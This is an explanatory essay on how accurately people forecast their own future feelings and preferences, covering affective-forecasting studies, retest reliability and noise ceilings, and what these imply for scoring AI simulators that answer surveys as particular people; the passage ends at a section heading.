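# How well people predict their own future and hypothetical preferences, and whether this limits AI simulators

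## What people predict about themselves, and what a simulator predicts about them

A self-prediction is a person's statement of what they will or would feel, choose or value at another time or in another situation, such as "I would hate living alone" or "I will never vote for that party". Psychologists and economists have compared such statements for decades with what the same people later felt, bought or believed. These comparisons are now also useful for evaluating simulators, which are AI models that receive information about a particular person, such as an interview or a set of survey answers, and answer questions as that person would. Some of these questions are about the person's future, situations the person has never been in, or what the person would think after long reflection. People are often wrong about these things themselves, so it is hard to say what a good score for a simulator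 would be.

### Four questions about one person

Maria, an invented example, is thirty and eats meat most days. A researcher asks her how far she agrees that "eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical", and she picks "slightly disagree" on a seven-point scale. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer put this statement to philosophy students in California for *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). They had chosen the topic for an earlier experiment, described in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, partly because they thought student opinion on it was "highly variable and probably unstable". An opinion like that may change, which leaves several things to predict. What will Maria answer if the researcher asks again in two weeks? What will she think in ten years? What would she choose in a situation she has never faced, say after moving in with a partner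 who keeps a vegetarian kitchen? And what would she conclude if she reflected on the question for a long time?

The correct answer to the two-week question is the one she gives in two weeks. Researchers who repeat a survey can compute retest agreement, the share of questions to which a person gives the same answer when asked again later. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports 79.5% agreement after two weeks among 1,052 American adults on items from the General Social Survey, a questionnaire on attitudes that social scientists use widely. Some of the people whose answers differed may have changed their minds, but others were probably unsure both times or read the question another way. Even a one-step move from "slightly disagree" to the middle of the scale counts as a different answer.

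The correct answer to the ten-year question is also the reply she gives when the time comes. The main difference from the two-week case is that someone has to wait ten years and find her again to learn it.

The question about the vegetarian kitchen is harder to check, because the correct answer is what Maria would in fact do there, and if she never moves in, nobody will observe it. A researcher can stage some situations, or look at people like Maria who did end up in such a household, but the second method only tests predictions about people like her. Her own statement of what she would do can't settle it either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, students' agreement that they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when it was available correlated at only −0.22 with how much meat they bought on campus. Students with firmer plans tended to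 buy less meat, as expected, but the link was weak.

A person's reflective view is what they would think after more information, time and careful thought than they have had, so no one has observed it. If Maria spent a year reading moral philosophy, a researcher could record her view at the end, but it would depend on the books she read and the people she argued with, and a second year might change it. Researchers can at best observe the effects of a little reflection. In a study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for fifty minutes, and half of them also saw a film. Among the 518 who answered both questionnaires, the share who agreed that eating such meat is unethical rose from 37% at the start of term to 54% a few days after the class.

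That is some way from a reflective view. The students had no assigned reading on the other side, and their teaching assistants may have influenced the outcome. Students whose assistant disclosed being vegetarian ended up somewhat more critical of meat than those whose assistant disclosed eating it, though the evidence for this difference is thin (about 200 students, p = 0.025). If the difference is real, "what Maria would conclude" might have more than one answer, depending on how the reflection went.

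### Repeating an answer and forecasting a changed one

Existing scores for simulators mostly measure how well a model predicts a person's withheld survey answers from other data about that person, which is narrower than the four questions. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes "digital twins", a common name for simulators, as models that predict a person's answers to new questions from their earlier survey responses. Its test data contain 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, with 88 of the questions withheld for the model to predict. Park and colleagues similarly gave a model each participant's two-hour interview and survey answers, withheld the target question, and asked the model to reply as that participant. In the latest version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulators matched 72.8% of the participants' answers on the General Social Survey.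 Always picking the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%.

The test measures a real ability, which is inferring from what Maria has said what she now thinks about something else. But it doesn't require predicting how Maria will change, so a model could do extremely well on it without any ability to predict which thirty-year-olds will turn against factory farming by forty.

The simplest prediction about the future is the no-change forecast, that a person's later answer will equal their present one. For some matters it is very hard to beat. Milfont, Satherley and colleagues (2021), in *To meat, or not to meat*, followed a large national sample of New Zealand adults, of whom 94.1% ate meat, and found a low probability of moving to a vegetarian or vegan diet within a year. Someone who predicts that a given meat eater will still eat meat next year will therefore very likely be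 right, even without knowing anything about who gives it up. Predicting which few people will give it up may be hard. Bryant, Ross and Flores (2023), in *Going through changes*, surveyed 1,529 British residents three times over a year. Their statistical models had little power to predict changes in what people ate, although they had measured motivation, exposure to animal advocacy and many other factors.

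Opinions can change faster than diets. In the California classes, agreement rose from 37% to 54%, so at least 17 in every 100 students went from not agreeing to agreeing within about six weeks. A perfect copy of everyone's first answers would therefore have predicted the later answer correctly for at most 83 in 100 students, and would have identified none of those who changed to agreeing. Measuring retest agreement beforehand would not have helped, because the students would not have taken the class between two tests given an ordinary two weeks apart.

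*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) separately scores how well models predict a person's initial belief and how well they predict changes in it. The study rebuilt an experiment in which people rated how far they believed a political statement, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve models received the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these people and went through the same steps. The best model's initial ratings correlated at 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. For changes in belief, the correlation was weak for every model, and the models shifted more than the people did, mostly towards the views around them. These were open models, several of them small, working from very thin descriptions, so the low correlations are a poor guide to how a frontier model given a two-hour interview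 would perform. Scoring the two predictions separately would still be useful for testing such a model.

A steady simulator is not necessarily accurate. Developers sometimes worry that a simulated character will drift over a long conversation, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares ways of preventing this, such as feeding the full description back to the model at intervals. It also warns that "stability is not validity", since the same methods will preserve a wrong profile as well as a right one. On the ten-year question, steadiness can itself be a mistake if the real Maria would have changed.

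### Copying the forecast or predicting the outcome

Suppose the researcher asks Maria today what she will think about factory farming in ten years, and she says she will never change her mind. At forty, she strongly agrees that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. What should a good simulator of Maria have said when the researcher asked?

The right reply depends on whether the simulator is meant to reproduce what Maria says about her future or predict the view she will actually hold. In the first case, it should say "I will never change my mind", because any other reply misrepresents her. In the second, that reply is wrong, and the more faithfully the simulator copies her, the more certain it is to be wrong. The two aims also require different data. Researchers can record her forecast the same afternoon, but they have to wait a decade for the outcome.

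Small differences in a prompt's wording can change whether a simulator should predict a person's forecast or the actual outcome. Given "You are Maria. What will you think in ten years?", it should predict Maria's forecast. It should predict the outcome if the prompt is "What will Maria think in ten years?" or "You are Maria, ten years from now. What do you think?", although the latter looks more like the first prompt. A psychologist studying how people misjudge their future wants the simulator to reproduce Maria's errors, whereas somebody deciding today on behalf of Maria at forty wants to know what she will actually think.

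*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that had asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The guesses differed from those ratings by 0.61 stars on average. A simulator that copied every guess perfectly would have no error when scored against the guesses, but it would still miss the later ratings by an average of 0.61 stars.

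Statements about the very near future can turn out to be wrong too. At the end of the meat ethics class, students could pledge anonymously to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that 248 students said in a later questionnaire that they had pledged, and 189 said they had kept the pledge. A pledge is more of a commitment than a forecast, and both figures are self-reported. Still, a simulator that treated each pledge as a prediction of the next day's meals would have been wrong about as many as 59 of the 248 students.

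Maria can say what she expects she would conclude after long reflection. Researchers can compare a simulator's prediction with her answer, but not with what she would really conclude. So when a simulator's prediction of a person's reflective view matches that person's own guess, this is evidence that the simulator can predict the guess. It is evidence about what the person would really conclude only to the extent that people are good at this kind of guess.

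### Three ways to score a prediction

How well people predict themselves also depends on how their predictions are scored, and some studies that seem to contradict each other just used different scoring methods. Three more invented people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are about to give up meat. Each forecasts how much they will miss it after a month, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (constantly), and a month later each reports how much they do. The table compares their forecasts with a baseline that uses only the group's average and guesses 4 for everyone.

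| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average error | Typical size of error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much they missed it | 6 | 4 | 2 | | | |
| Their own forecasts | 9 | 7 | 5 | +3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same guess for everybody | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.3 | none |

The average error is the mean of each person's forecast minus their outcome. Overshooting and undershooting cancel, so it measures whether the forecasts lean in one direction. All three people overshot by three points, so their average error is +3. The typical size of error ignores the sign and measures how far off the forecasts were in either direction. (Where answers fall into categories, as in much of the General Social Survey, the share of exact matches serves a similar purpose.) Correlation across people measures how closely higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. An error that everybody shares does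 not affect it. Ana expected to miss meat most and did, Chloe expected to miss it least and did, and the forecasts correlate perfectly with the outcomes even though every forecast was too high.

Guessing the same value for everyone does better on the other two measures. It has no overall bias, and its errors are less than half the size. But it can't distinguish Ana from Chloe, and a correlation can't be computed when every guess is the same.

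Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies, in which 1,074 participants forecast a feeling and later reported it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they found that people appear to be better forecasters when judged on whether those who expected to feel worst did feel worst than when judged on how far their forecasts were off. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients mostly take a positive test less badly than they had expected. The clinic can still use their forecasts to decide who should see a counsellor first, because it only needs to know who is likely to feel worse than others.

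People predicted their own film ratings reasonably well on all three measures. Their guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings and typically missed by 0.61 stars. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on the same site that found members' expectations were neither too high nor too low on average.

Simulators' predictions, like people's, can correlate well with real scores and still have large errors. When Park and colleagues had models estimate participants' scores on five personality traits, simulators that knew only a person's demographic details reached a correlation of 0.73, but their typical error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as assigning everyone the sample average. Simulators built from interviews and simulators built from surveys correlated almost equally well with the real scores (0.83 and 0.82), but the interview version had larger errors (0.57 points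 against 0.49). A claim that a simulator is "as accurate as the person" therefore means little unless it specifies whether accuracy is measured by correlation or by error.

People's accuracy about their own future, as measured by the human scores above, may be only a benchmark for a simulator rather than a ceiling. A ceiling is a score that no predictor can exceed, given stated information and a stated way of scoring. A benchmark is a score used for comparison, which a predictor may exceed, and Park and colleagues use that word for their 79.5%. Ana, Ben and Chloe, for example, all overshot by three points. An outsider who had watched other people give up meat, and had learned that they tend to overshoot by about three, could subtract three from each forecast and predict all of them better than they predicted themselves. Some part of any outcome is surely unpredictable, such as the mood and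 the company on the evening somebody watches a film, and how far that limits a model's score can partly be calculated.

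## When a human score limits a model's score

Even if people match their own earlier answers on only 79.5% of survey questions, a simulator could match those answers more often. The example of one undecided person is enough to show this. Machine learning researchers have often assumed otherwise, treating human agreement as an upper limit on a model's score.

### How a fixed guess beats the person's own second answer

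Suppose Maria is unsure whether most people can be trusted. Each time a researcher asks her, she says "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, independently of her earlier answers. If the researcher asks twice, she says "yes" both times with probability 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and "no" both times with probability 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), so her two answers match 68% of the time. A predictor that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time.

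Maria's second answer is a worse prediction than a fixed guess of "yes" because it varies too, so either of the two answers being compared may be her less usual "no". A simulator that varied as she does, saying "yes" in a random 80% of its runs, would also score 68%. Existing simulators behave more like the fixed guess. When Park and colleagues ran their simulators built from interviews and surveys twice for 200 participants, the two runs matched on 95% of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 80% for the participants' own two sets of answers.

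The same reasoning works for questions with more than two answers. Say that a person picks answer i with probability pᵢ on each occasion. Her agreement with herself is the sum of all the pᵢ². The best possible guess is her most likely answer, which is right with a probability equal to the largest pᵢ; call it m. Each pᵢ² is at most m × pᵢ, and the pᵢ add up to 1, so the sum of squares is at most m. But m² is itself one of the squares, so the sum is also at least m². Therefore:

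agreement with herself ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ √(agreement with herself)

| Answer probabilities | Agreement with herself | Best possible accuracy | Square root of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 68% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 71% |

Both inequalities still hold when averaged over many people and questions, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If R is the average retest agreement, the average best accuracy lies between R and √R. For R = 79.5%, that is between 79.5% and 89.2%.

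Where the ceiling lies in this range depends on how people's inconsistency is spread over the questions. In one hypothetical population, people have a settled answer to 59% of yes/no questions and answer the other 41% at random. They agree with themselves on 79.5% of questions, and no predictor could be right more often than that. In another, people give their usual answer to each question 88.4% of the time. Their retest agreement is also 79.5%, but a predictor that knew their usual answers would be right 88.4% of the time. A researcher would need at least four rounds of answers to begin to tell these populations apart. After three rounds, people in both would have given the same answer every time on about 69% of questions. After four, the figure would be 64% in the first population and 61% in the second.

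So dividing a simulator's accuracy by retest agreement, as Park and colleagues do in one of their analyses, can be misleading. A perfect predictor might score as much as 1.12 on this measure. Their simulators built from interviews and surveys score 0.92, but they would score 0.82 if their accuracy were divided by a ceiling of 89.2% instead.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a version of the square-root bound for annotators, the people who label texts or images for AI researchers, when nobody can observe the correct label. Their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement (counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves), provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Replacing the annotators with Maria's answers on different days, and the correct label with her most likely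 answer, gives the bound above.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulated data to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's score. They generated yes/no labels from two annotators who followed the same noisy rule, trained a simple statistical model on some of the labels, and tested it on others. The annotators agreed with each other at an F1 score of 0.58 (F1 measures how well two sets of labels match, from 0 to 1), while the model scored 0.67 against their labels. The paper notes that two annotators with an identical rule are equivalent to one person answering twice. Real systems have also outperformed the agreement between their annotators. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier count by Boguslav and Cohen of 20 such systems across six papers.

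The simulated model could also do worse than the annotators' agreement, as it did when the researchers withheld a variable that strongly affected the annotators' answers. Today's simulators are probably in a similar position, since a two-hour interview leaves out a lot. None of the models that Park and colleagues tested reached 79.5% on the General Social Survey. The best, an open model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 75.2%. A better-informed model could exceed 79.5% without any paradox.

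### Memory and real change between two tests

All of this assumes that Maria answers independently each time and that her probabilities stay the same. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they define a "true score". Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability* describes it as the average of imaginary repeated measurements in which the person would "experience each measurement as if it were the first time".

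Real people may remember their earlier answers. Suppose Maria remembers and repeats her first answer in half of all retests, and answers afresh in the other half. Her agreement with herself rises from 68% to 84% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68), but always guessing "yes" is still right only 80% of the time. The lower end of the range no longer holds, because retest agreement is now higher than the best possible accuracy. The upper end still holds, but it is less informative because inflating R also inflates its square root. If the people behind the 79.5% figure remembered some of their answers, the true ceiling could be below 79.5%.

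Real changes of opinion have the opposite effect. Suppose Maria firmly said "no" in June, moved to a friendlier town, and firmly said "yes" in July. The retest counts this as inconsistency, even though a well-informed predictor could have predicted both answers. For this reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on reliability. When opinions change between tests, even √R may be lower than the best score a model could reach.

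A shorter interval between test and retest leaves less time for attitudes to change, but people probably remember more of their earlier answers. Park and colleagues found higher consistency in their two-week retest than in the General Social Survey's own panels, which re-interview people after two years, on 108 of 131 shared questions. They expected this, since few such attitudes should change in two weeks. But people also remember their answers better after two weeks, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra consistency comes from memory and how much from stable attitudes.

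### The same limit for correlations

For questions with graded answers, researchers often report correlations rather than exact matches. A simple model splits each answer into a stable part, T, and a passing part, E, which reflects mood, guesswork or a slip of attention and is unrelated to T and to the passing part of any other answer. The correlation between a person's answers on two occasions, taken across many people, is then

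retest reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)),

the share of the variation in answers that is stable. A perfect predictor of T would correlate with a single answer at the square root of this share. The reason is the same as before: in a retest both answers contain passing influences, whereas a prediction of T contains none.

Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on graded questions from the General Social Survey. A model that perfectly predicted each person's stable leaning would therefore correlate at √0.76 = 0.87 with a single round of answers. On yes/no questions, the retest correlation was 0.88, so the limit is 0.94.

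People often treat reliability as the highest correlation a model could reach, but that limit is the square root of reliability. Neuroscientists, who also test models against noisy data, call the limit a noise ceiling. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree et al., 2025) explains that reliability, though expressed as a correlation, is the largest share of variance a perfect model could explain. In the paper's literature review, mistaking reliability for the highest possible correlation was the most common reading. This mistake sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to perfect than they are. If reliability is 0.76, the highest possible correlation is 0.87, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.64 reaches 73% of the ceiling, but it would appear to reach 84% if 0.76 were used instead.

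The limit also depends on what the predictor knows. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the best possible correlation as √(Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)), where Y is the answer, X is what the predictor knows, and E[Y|X] is the average answer given that information. If Maria tends to say "no" after a bad journey to work, someone who knows about the journey can predict variation that looks like noise to everyone else. The 80% and 0.87 limits apply to predictors that know a person's habits but not what kind of day they are having.

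Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that some standard estimates of the ceiling are too low when a subject's internal state changes how the brain responds from one trial to the next, because they treat reproducible variation as noise.

Some researchers who compare vision models with human judgements therefore report a lower and an upper limit. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019) and *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), the lower limit is the score from predicting each participant's judgements with the average of the other participants' judgements. The upper limit is the best score that a single set of predictions could achieve across all participants. Comparable limits for one person would require many answers from that person to the same question, and a two-round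 survey provides only two.

### Spearman's correction and its risks

Instead of comparing a correlation with a limit below 1, a researcher can try to estimate what it would be without the passing influences. Spearman's correction for unreliability, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, does this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

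corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Park and colleagues' simulators correlated at 0.64 with participants on graded questions. The participants' reliability was 0.76, and the simulators' reliability, measured by running them twice, was 0.98. Dividing 0.64 by √(0.76 × 0.98), which is about 0.86, gives a corrected correlation of 0.74. This estimates how closely a simulator's typical answers follow people's typical answers. A perfect simulator would score 1.

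The corrected figure is useful to someone who cares about Maria's settled view and regards any single answer as a poor measurement of it. For predicting what she will say on Tuesday, the correlation is still 0.64, because that answer will also reflect the passing influences.

The correction also depends on accurate reliability estimates. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) notes that the retest coefficient relies on perfectly stable true scores. If opinions changed between the tests, the estimated reliability is too low and the corrected correlation too high. In the example above, a retest correlation below about 0.42 would have produced a corrected value greater than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. If people remember their earlier answers, they look more reliable than they are, and the simulator looks less accurate than it is.

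Another problem arises when the simulator's input and the answers it has to predict come from the same day. Suppose a participant has had a terrible week and is gloomy in both the interview and the survey. A simulator could pick up the gloom from the interview and match the survey answers partly for that reason. If the gloom has gone two weeks later, it counts as noise in the retest, and the correction gives the simulator extra credit for noise that it had predicted. This could have happened in Park and colleagues' study, where participants did the interview and first survey in the same round. Scoring the simulators against the second round of answers should remove most of the effect. The researchers did this for accuracy and got the same ranking of simulators, but the size of the scores could still have been affected.

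The correction also doesn't remove errors that a person makes every time. If Maria always overstates how often she votes, the overstatement is part of her stable answer, and a simulator with a corrected correlation of 1 may have learned to predict what she says about her voting rather than how often she votes. No equivalent correction exists for exact matches, as Park and colleagues point out, so the range from R to √R is still needed.

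### What people cannot know and what they misuse

So far the target has been an answer that a researcher can ask for again. A person's forecast of the future can be wrong either because they lacked information that would have settled the matter or because they made poor use of the information available.

Squared error separates the two neatly. Let Y be the outcome, f the person's forecast, and b the best forecast that anyone could make from the person's information, which for squared error is the average outcome over all cases where the information is the same. Then:

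average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − b)² + average of (b − f)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains given the person's information. The second is the error added by misusing that information. There is no cross-term because, given the information, the outcomes' deviations from b average to zero, so they can't be correlated with a forecast based on the same information.

In a larger hypothetical group, people giving up meat forecast on a ten-point scale how much they will miss it after a month. They overestimate by 1.5 points on average, and their individual errors have a variance of 1, so their average squared error is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. As with Ana, Ben and Chloe, an outsider who has learned the average error from an earlier group can subtract it, which reduces the average squared error to 1. This requires no new knowledge of any individual and doesn't change the correlation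 between forecasts and outcomes.

The remaining 1 may also include some misuse of information. Suppose half of the group forecast 8 and average 6, while the other half forecast 5 and average 4. They overshoot by 2 and 1, or 1.5 on average. Subtracting 1.5 from every forecast gives 6.5 and 3.5, each half a point from the right average, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. A predictor that also learned from the earlier group how strongly people exaggerate their differences could remove this too, reducing the error to 0.75. At least 2.5 of the original 3.25 therefore came from misusing information. The other 0.75 is only an upper limit on the error from what the group could not have known, because each person knew more than the number they gave.

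Removing only average errors can also make a simulator's averages more realistic without making it much better at telling one person from another. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models answer personality questionnaires on behalf of real people, then corrected the answers using some of those people's actual responses. Removing the average error on each question largely eliminated the differences in mean scores. It had little effect on how well the models' answers to individual questions correlated with people's own, or on the correlations between trait scores after a correction for unreliability.

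Average errors are worth correcting only if they are fairly consistent, and at least some are. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, lists several cases in which people overestimate how likely they are to do something generous or civic, such as buying a flower for charity or voting.

Some of these errors also seem to occur because people fail to use what they know, rather than because they don't know enough. In research by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning, which The Psychologist also describes, people had some insight into how circumstances would change their peers' behaviour but did not apply it when predicting their own.

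### When self-prediction would be a ceiling

A person also has information that others lack. Maria may know that she is planning to leave her partner, or that she felt sick during a film about slaughterhouses and told no one. *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010) sets out the psychologist Simine Vazire's model, which predicts that people judge their own inner traits, such as anxiety and optimism, better than others do. It also predicts that others who know them well are better judges of their overt behaviour, such as how funny or assertive they are, partly because it is hard to see one's own behaviour objectively. An outsider may also have records of what happened to thousands of people who once answered as Maria does now, or know that her employer is about to close her office.

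A simulator could have both kinds of information. If its input includes Maria's own forecast, it can repeat that forecast, so a simulator that used its information ideally would do at least as well as she does on average. But real models don't always use extra information well. Park and colleagues found that simulators given interviews and survey answers predicted people's choices in games for real money no better than simulators given only demographic details.

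Maria's accuracy limits a simulator's only if she makes the best possible use of what she knows and the simulator has no relevant information that she lacks. Then no simulator can beat her on average, because she could work out from her information anything it could compute from its own. Both must also predict the same outcome and be scored the same way, since the best forecast under one scoring method can be a poor one under another. If Maria has a 60% chance of ending up at 1 on a seven-point scale and a 40% chance of ending up at 7, a forecast of 3.4 has the smallest expected squared error, but a forecast of 1 is the most likely to be exactly right.

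These conditions are hard to meet. If people's forecasts have a consistent average error, they are not making the best use of their information, at least as a group. A simulator that has learned from the experiences of many other people will also often have relevant information that Maria lacks. When the conditions fail, her accuracy is a benchmark, and only testing can show whether a simulator can beat it.

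There is a true ceiling in both cases, but it is much harder to estimate for the distant future. To estimate how much of Maria's two-week inconsistency is unpredictable, a researcher can ask her the same question many times. But nobody can rerun the ten years before she turns forty to see how differently they might have gone. Researchers can still say that the unavoidable error is, on average, no larger than the error of the best predictor anyone has built from the same information.

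## Experiments on predicted and experienced feelings

Feelings are a convenient way to test self-prediction because researchers can often collect both the forecast and the outcome within a few weeks. In the standard design, people imagine an event, such as their football team losing, and rate how happy they would be some time afterwards. After the event has happened and that time has passed, they rate how happy they are. Psychologists call such predictions of feelings affective forecasts. The best-known finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. People often expect to be happier after good events, and unhappier after bad ones, than they turn out to be.

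Some studies ask the same people to predict their feelings and later report them. Others compare one group's forecasts with the reports of another group that has already been through the event. This second design can reveal an average error if the two groups are otherwise alike, but it can't show whether the people who expected to feel worst did feel worst, because no one gives both a forecast and a report.

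### Break-ups and tenure decisions

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, compared different groups of students at the University of Texas. The 194 students who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship predicted that two months after one, they would rate their general happiness at 3.89 on average, on a seven-point scale. The 36 who had been through a break-up within the past two months averaged 5.42, slightly above the 5.27 of those who never had. Students without a partner predicted the effect of gaining one much more accurately. They expected 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had been in one for longer than that averaged 5.71.

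Some of the students who had been through a break-up may have wanted it, which Gilbert and colleagues recognised could explain why they weren't unhappier. They therefore also studied tenure decisions, which determine whether a junior academic gets a permanent post, because almost nobody wants to be refused one. At the same university, 33 assistant professors forecast their general happiness after either decision. Another 67 people, 47 who had received tenure and 20 who had not, reported their actual general happiness.

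| | With tenure: forecast | With tenure: reported | Without tenure: forecast | Without tenure: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, and the actual difference between the groups was about 0.5. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, later wrote that professors who got tenure were no happier than those who didn't. The data don't establish this, because only seven people had missed out on tenure within the previous five years, and the statistical test is compatible with a real difference of up to about 1.7 points. Gilbert and colleagues themselves urged caution. The forecasts look exaggerated, but tenure may well affect happiness.

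### Thinking only about the event

Wilson and colleagues tested what they call focalism as an explanation for the impact bias. Focalism is the tendency of people forecasting their feelings after an event to think too much about that event and too little about everything else that will occupy them. For example, someone imagining the week after a lost match pictures the defeat but not the classes, meals and deadlines.

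The researchers recruited 88 students who followed college football, a month or two before a match between their universities. About half first filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the match, estimating how much time they would spend studying, eating, seeing friends and so on. All the students then predicted how happy they would be, and how much they would think about the match, if their team won and if it lost. Those who had filled in the diary expected that, in the days after the match, they would think about it less and their happiness would stay closer to its present level.

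The diary made forecasts milder, but nobody recorded how these students felt afterwards, so we can't tell whether the milder forecasts were more accurate. Two years later, the researchers asked 263 fans at the two universities how happy they were on the Monday or Tuesday after several matches. Fans were no happier after a win than after a loss. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 answers mentioned the match.

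Another study followed the same 27 students throughout, and their team won. On a nine-point scale, students who had not filled in the diary expected to be 1.43 points happier than when they made the forecast, but the day after the win they were 0.14 points less happy. Students who had filled it in expected to be 0.08 points happier and were 0.54 points less happy. The average error was therefore 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it. This difference is large, but in so small a sample it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

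The fans' happiness barely changed, so anything that moved their forecasts closer to how happy they already were would have improved them. Forecasting no change would have given a smaller average error than the students' own forecasts, with or without the diary. A diary of everyday activities might make forecasts worse before an event that does transform people's lives.

### Failing to foresee one's own coping

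Gilbert and colleagues proposed another cause. People find reasons why a failure wasn't their fault, or decide that the partner who left was never right for them, usually without noticing. The researchers call these habits the psychological immune system, and the failure to foresee their effect immune neglect. People have little need to explain away good fortune, so immune neglect should lead to overestimates only for bad events. The students' forecasts fit this pattern, with a large error for break-ups and almost none for new relationships, whereas focalism alone should lead to overestimates for both.

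A more direct test compares setbacks that are easy to explain away with setbacks that are not. A job applicant can more easily dismiss a rejection by one careless interviewer than a rejection by a whole panel. If people understood how they cope, they would expect to recover faster in the easier case. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in laboratory experiments involving unflattering personality feedback, an account of a child's death and rejection by an employer. Participants predicted equally lasting distress whether or not the event was easy to explain away, and overestimated it in both cases.

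Focalism can't easily explain this result, because two rejections may be equally absorbing to imagine, which gives no reason under focalism to expect people to recover from them differently.

### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

The break-up, tenure and football studies all asked people about their happiness in general. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that this way of asking exaggerates the impact bias. Suppose a researcher asks Maria to imagine that her partner leaves her and to predict how happy she will be in general two months later. She may take this to mean how she will feel when she thinks about the break-up. Two months after a real break-up, the researcher asks how happy she is these days without mentioning it, and she answers on a day when she is thinking mostly about work. Her forecast could be accurate as she understood the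 question, but the study would still conclude that she overestimated the break-up's effect.

How people feel about an event can differ a lot from how they feel day to day. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their emotions in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday emotions had not changed, though they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger about the attacks.

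Levine and colleagues followed 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be a few days after an Obama victory. Their predictions were almost the same whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. After the election, each student answered one of the two questions, chosen at random. Both camps had overestimated the effect on their general happiness, by about half a standard deviation among Obama's supporters and almost one and a half among McCain's. When asked how they felt about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had predicted.

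Students' forecasts correlated at 0.89 with their feelings about the election result and at only 0.30 with their general happiness. The 0.89 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because it pools students who expected to be happy about the result (about 7.5 on a nine-point scale) with students who expected to be unhappy (about 3). Anyone who knew which candidate a student favoured could have predicted much of that difference.

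The correlation was lower in a study of exam grades. Levine and colleagues had 181 students predict their feelings two weeks before an exam and report them within a week of getting their grade. Among students who answered questions about the grade itself and did worse than they had expected, the average forecast (4.34) was close to the average report (4.04). But across all the students who answered these questions, forecasts and feelings correlated at only 0.31. This is likely in part because each student made only one forecast for a "lower than expected" grade, which could mean anything from a slightly worse grade to a fail.

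Levine and colleagues also checked whether people misread the general question. In a survey about the next presidential election, 99 students answered the general question and then chose between two descriptions of what it had meant, one about the election result and one about their mood. In two versions of this check, 75% and 81% chose the one about the election result. In the exam study, some students answered two questions before the general one: how they would feel about the grade, and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students with disappointing grades, those who answered these questions first overestimated their unhappiness by 0.63 points on average, compared with 1.94 for the others.

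It is less clear how much of this improvement came from understanding the question better. In a follow-up with 163 students, the extra questions raised predicted happiness after a bad grade by 1.46 points. Differences in how the students said they had read the general question accounted for only about 0.14 points of this. Choosing between two descriptions is a crude measure of how someone read a question, so misreading may have mattered more than that, but the extra questions probably also changed the forecasts in some other way.

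### The dispute over the earlier studies

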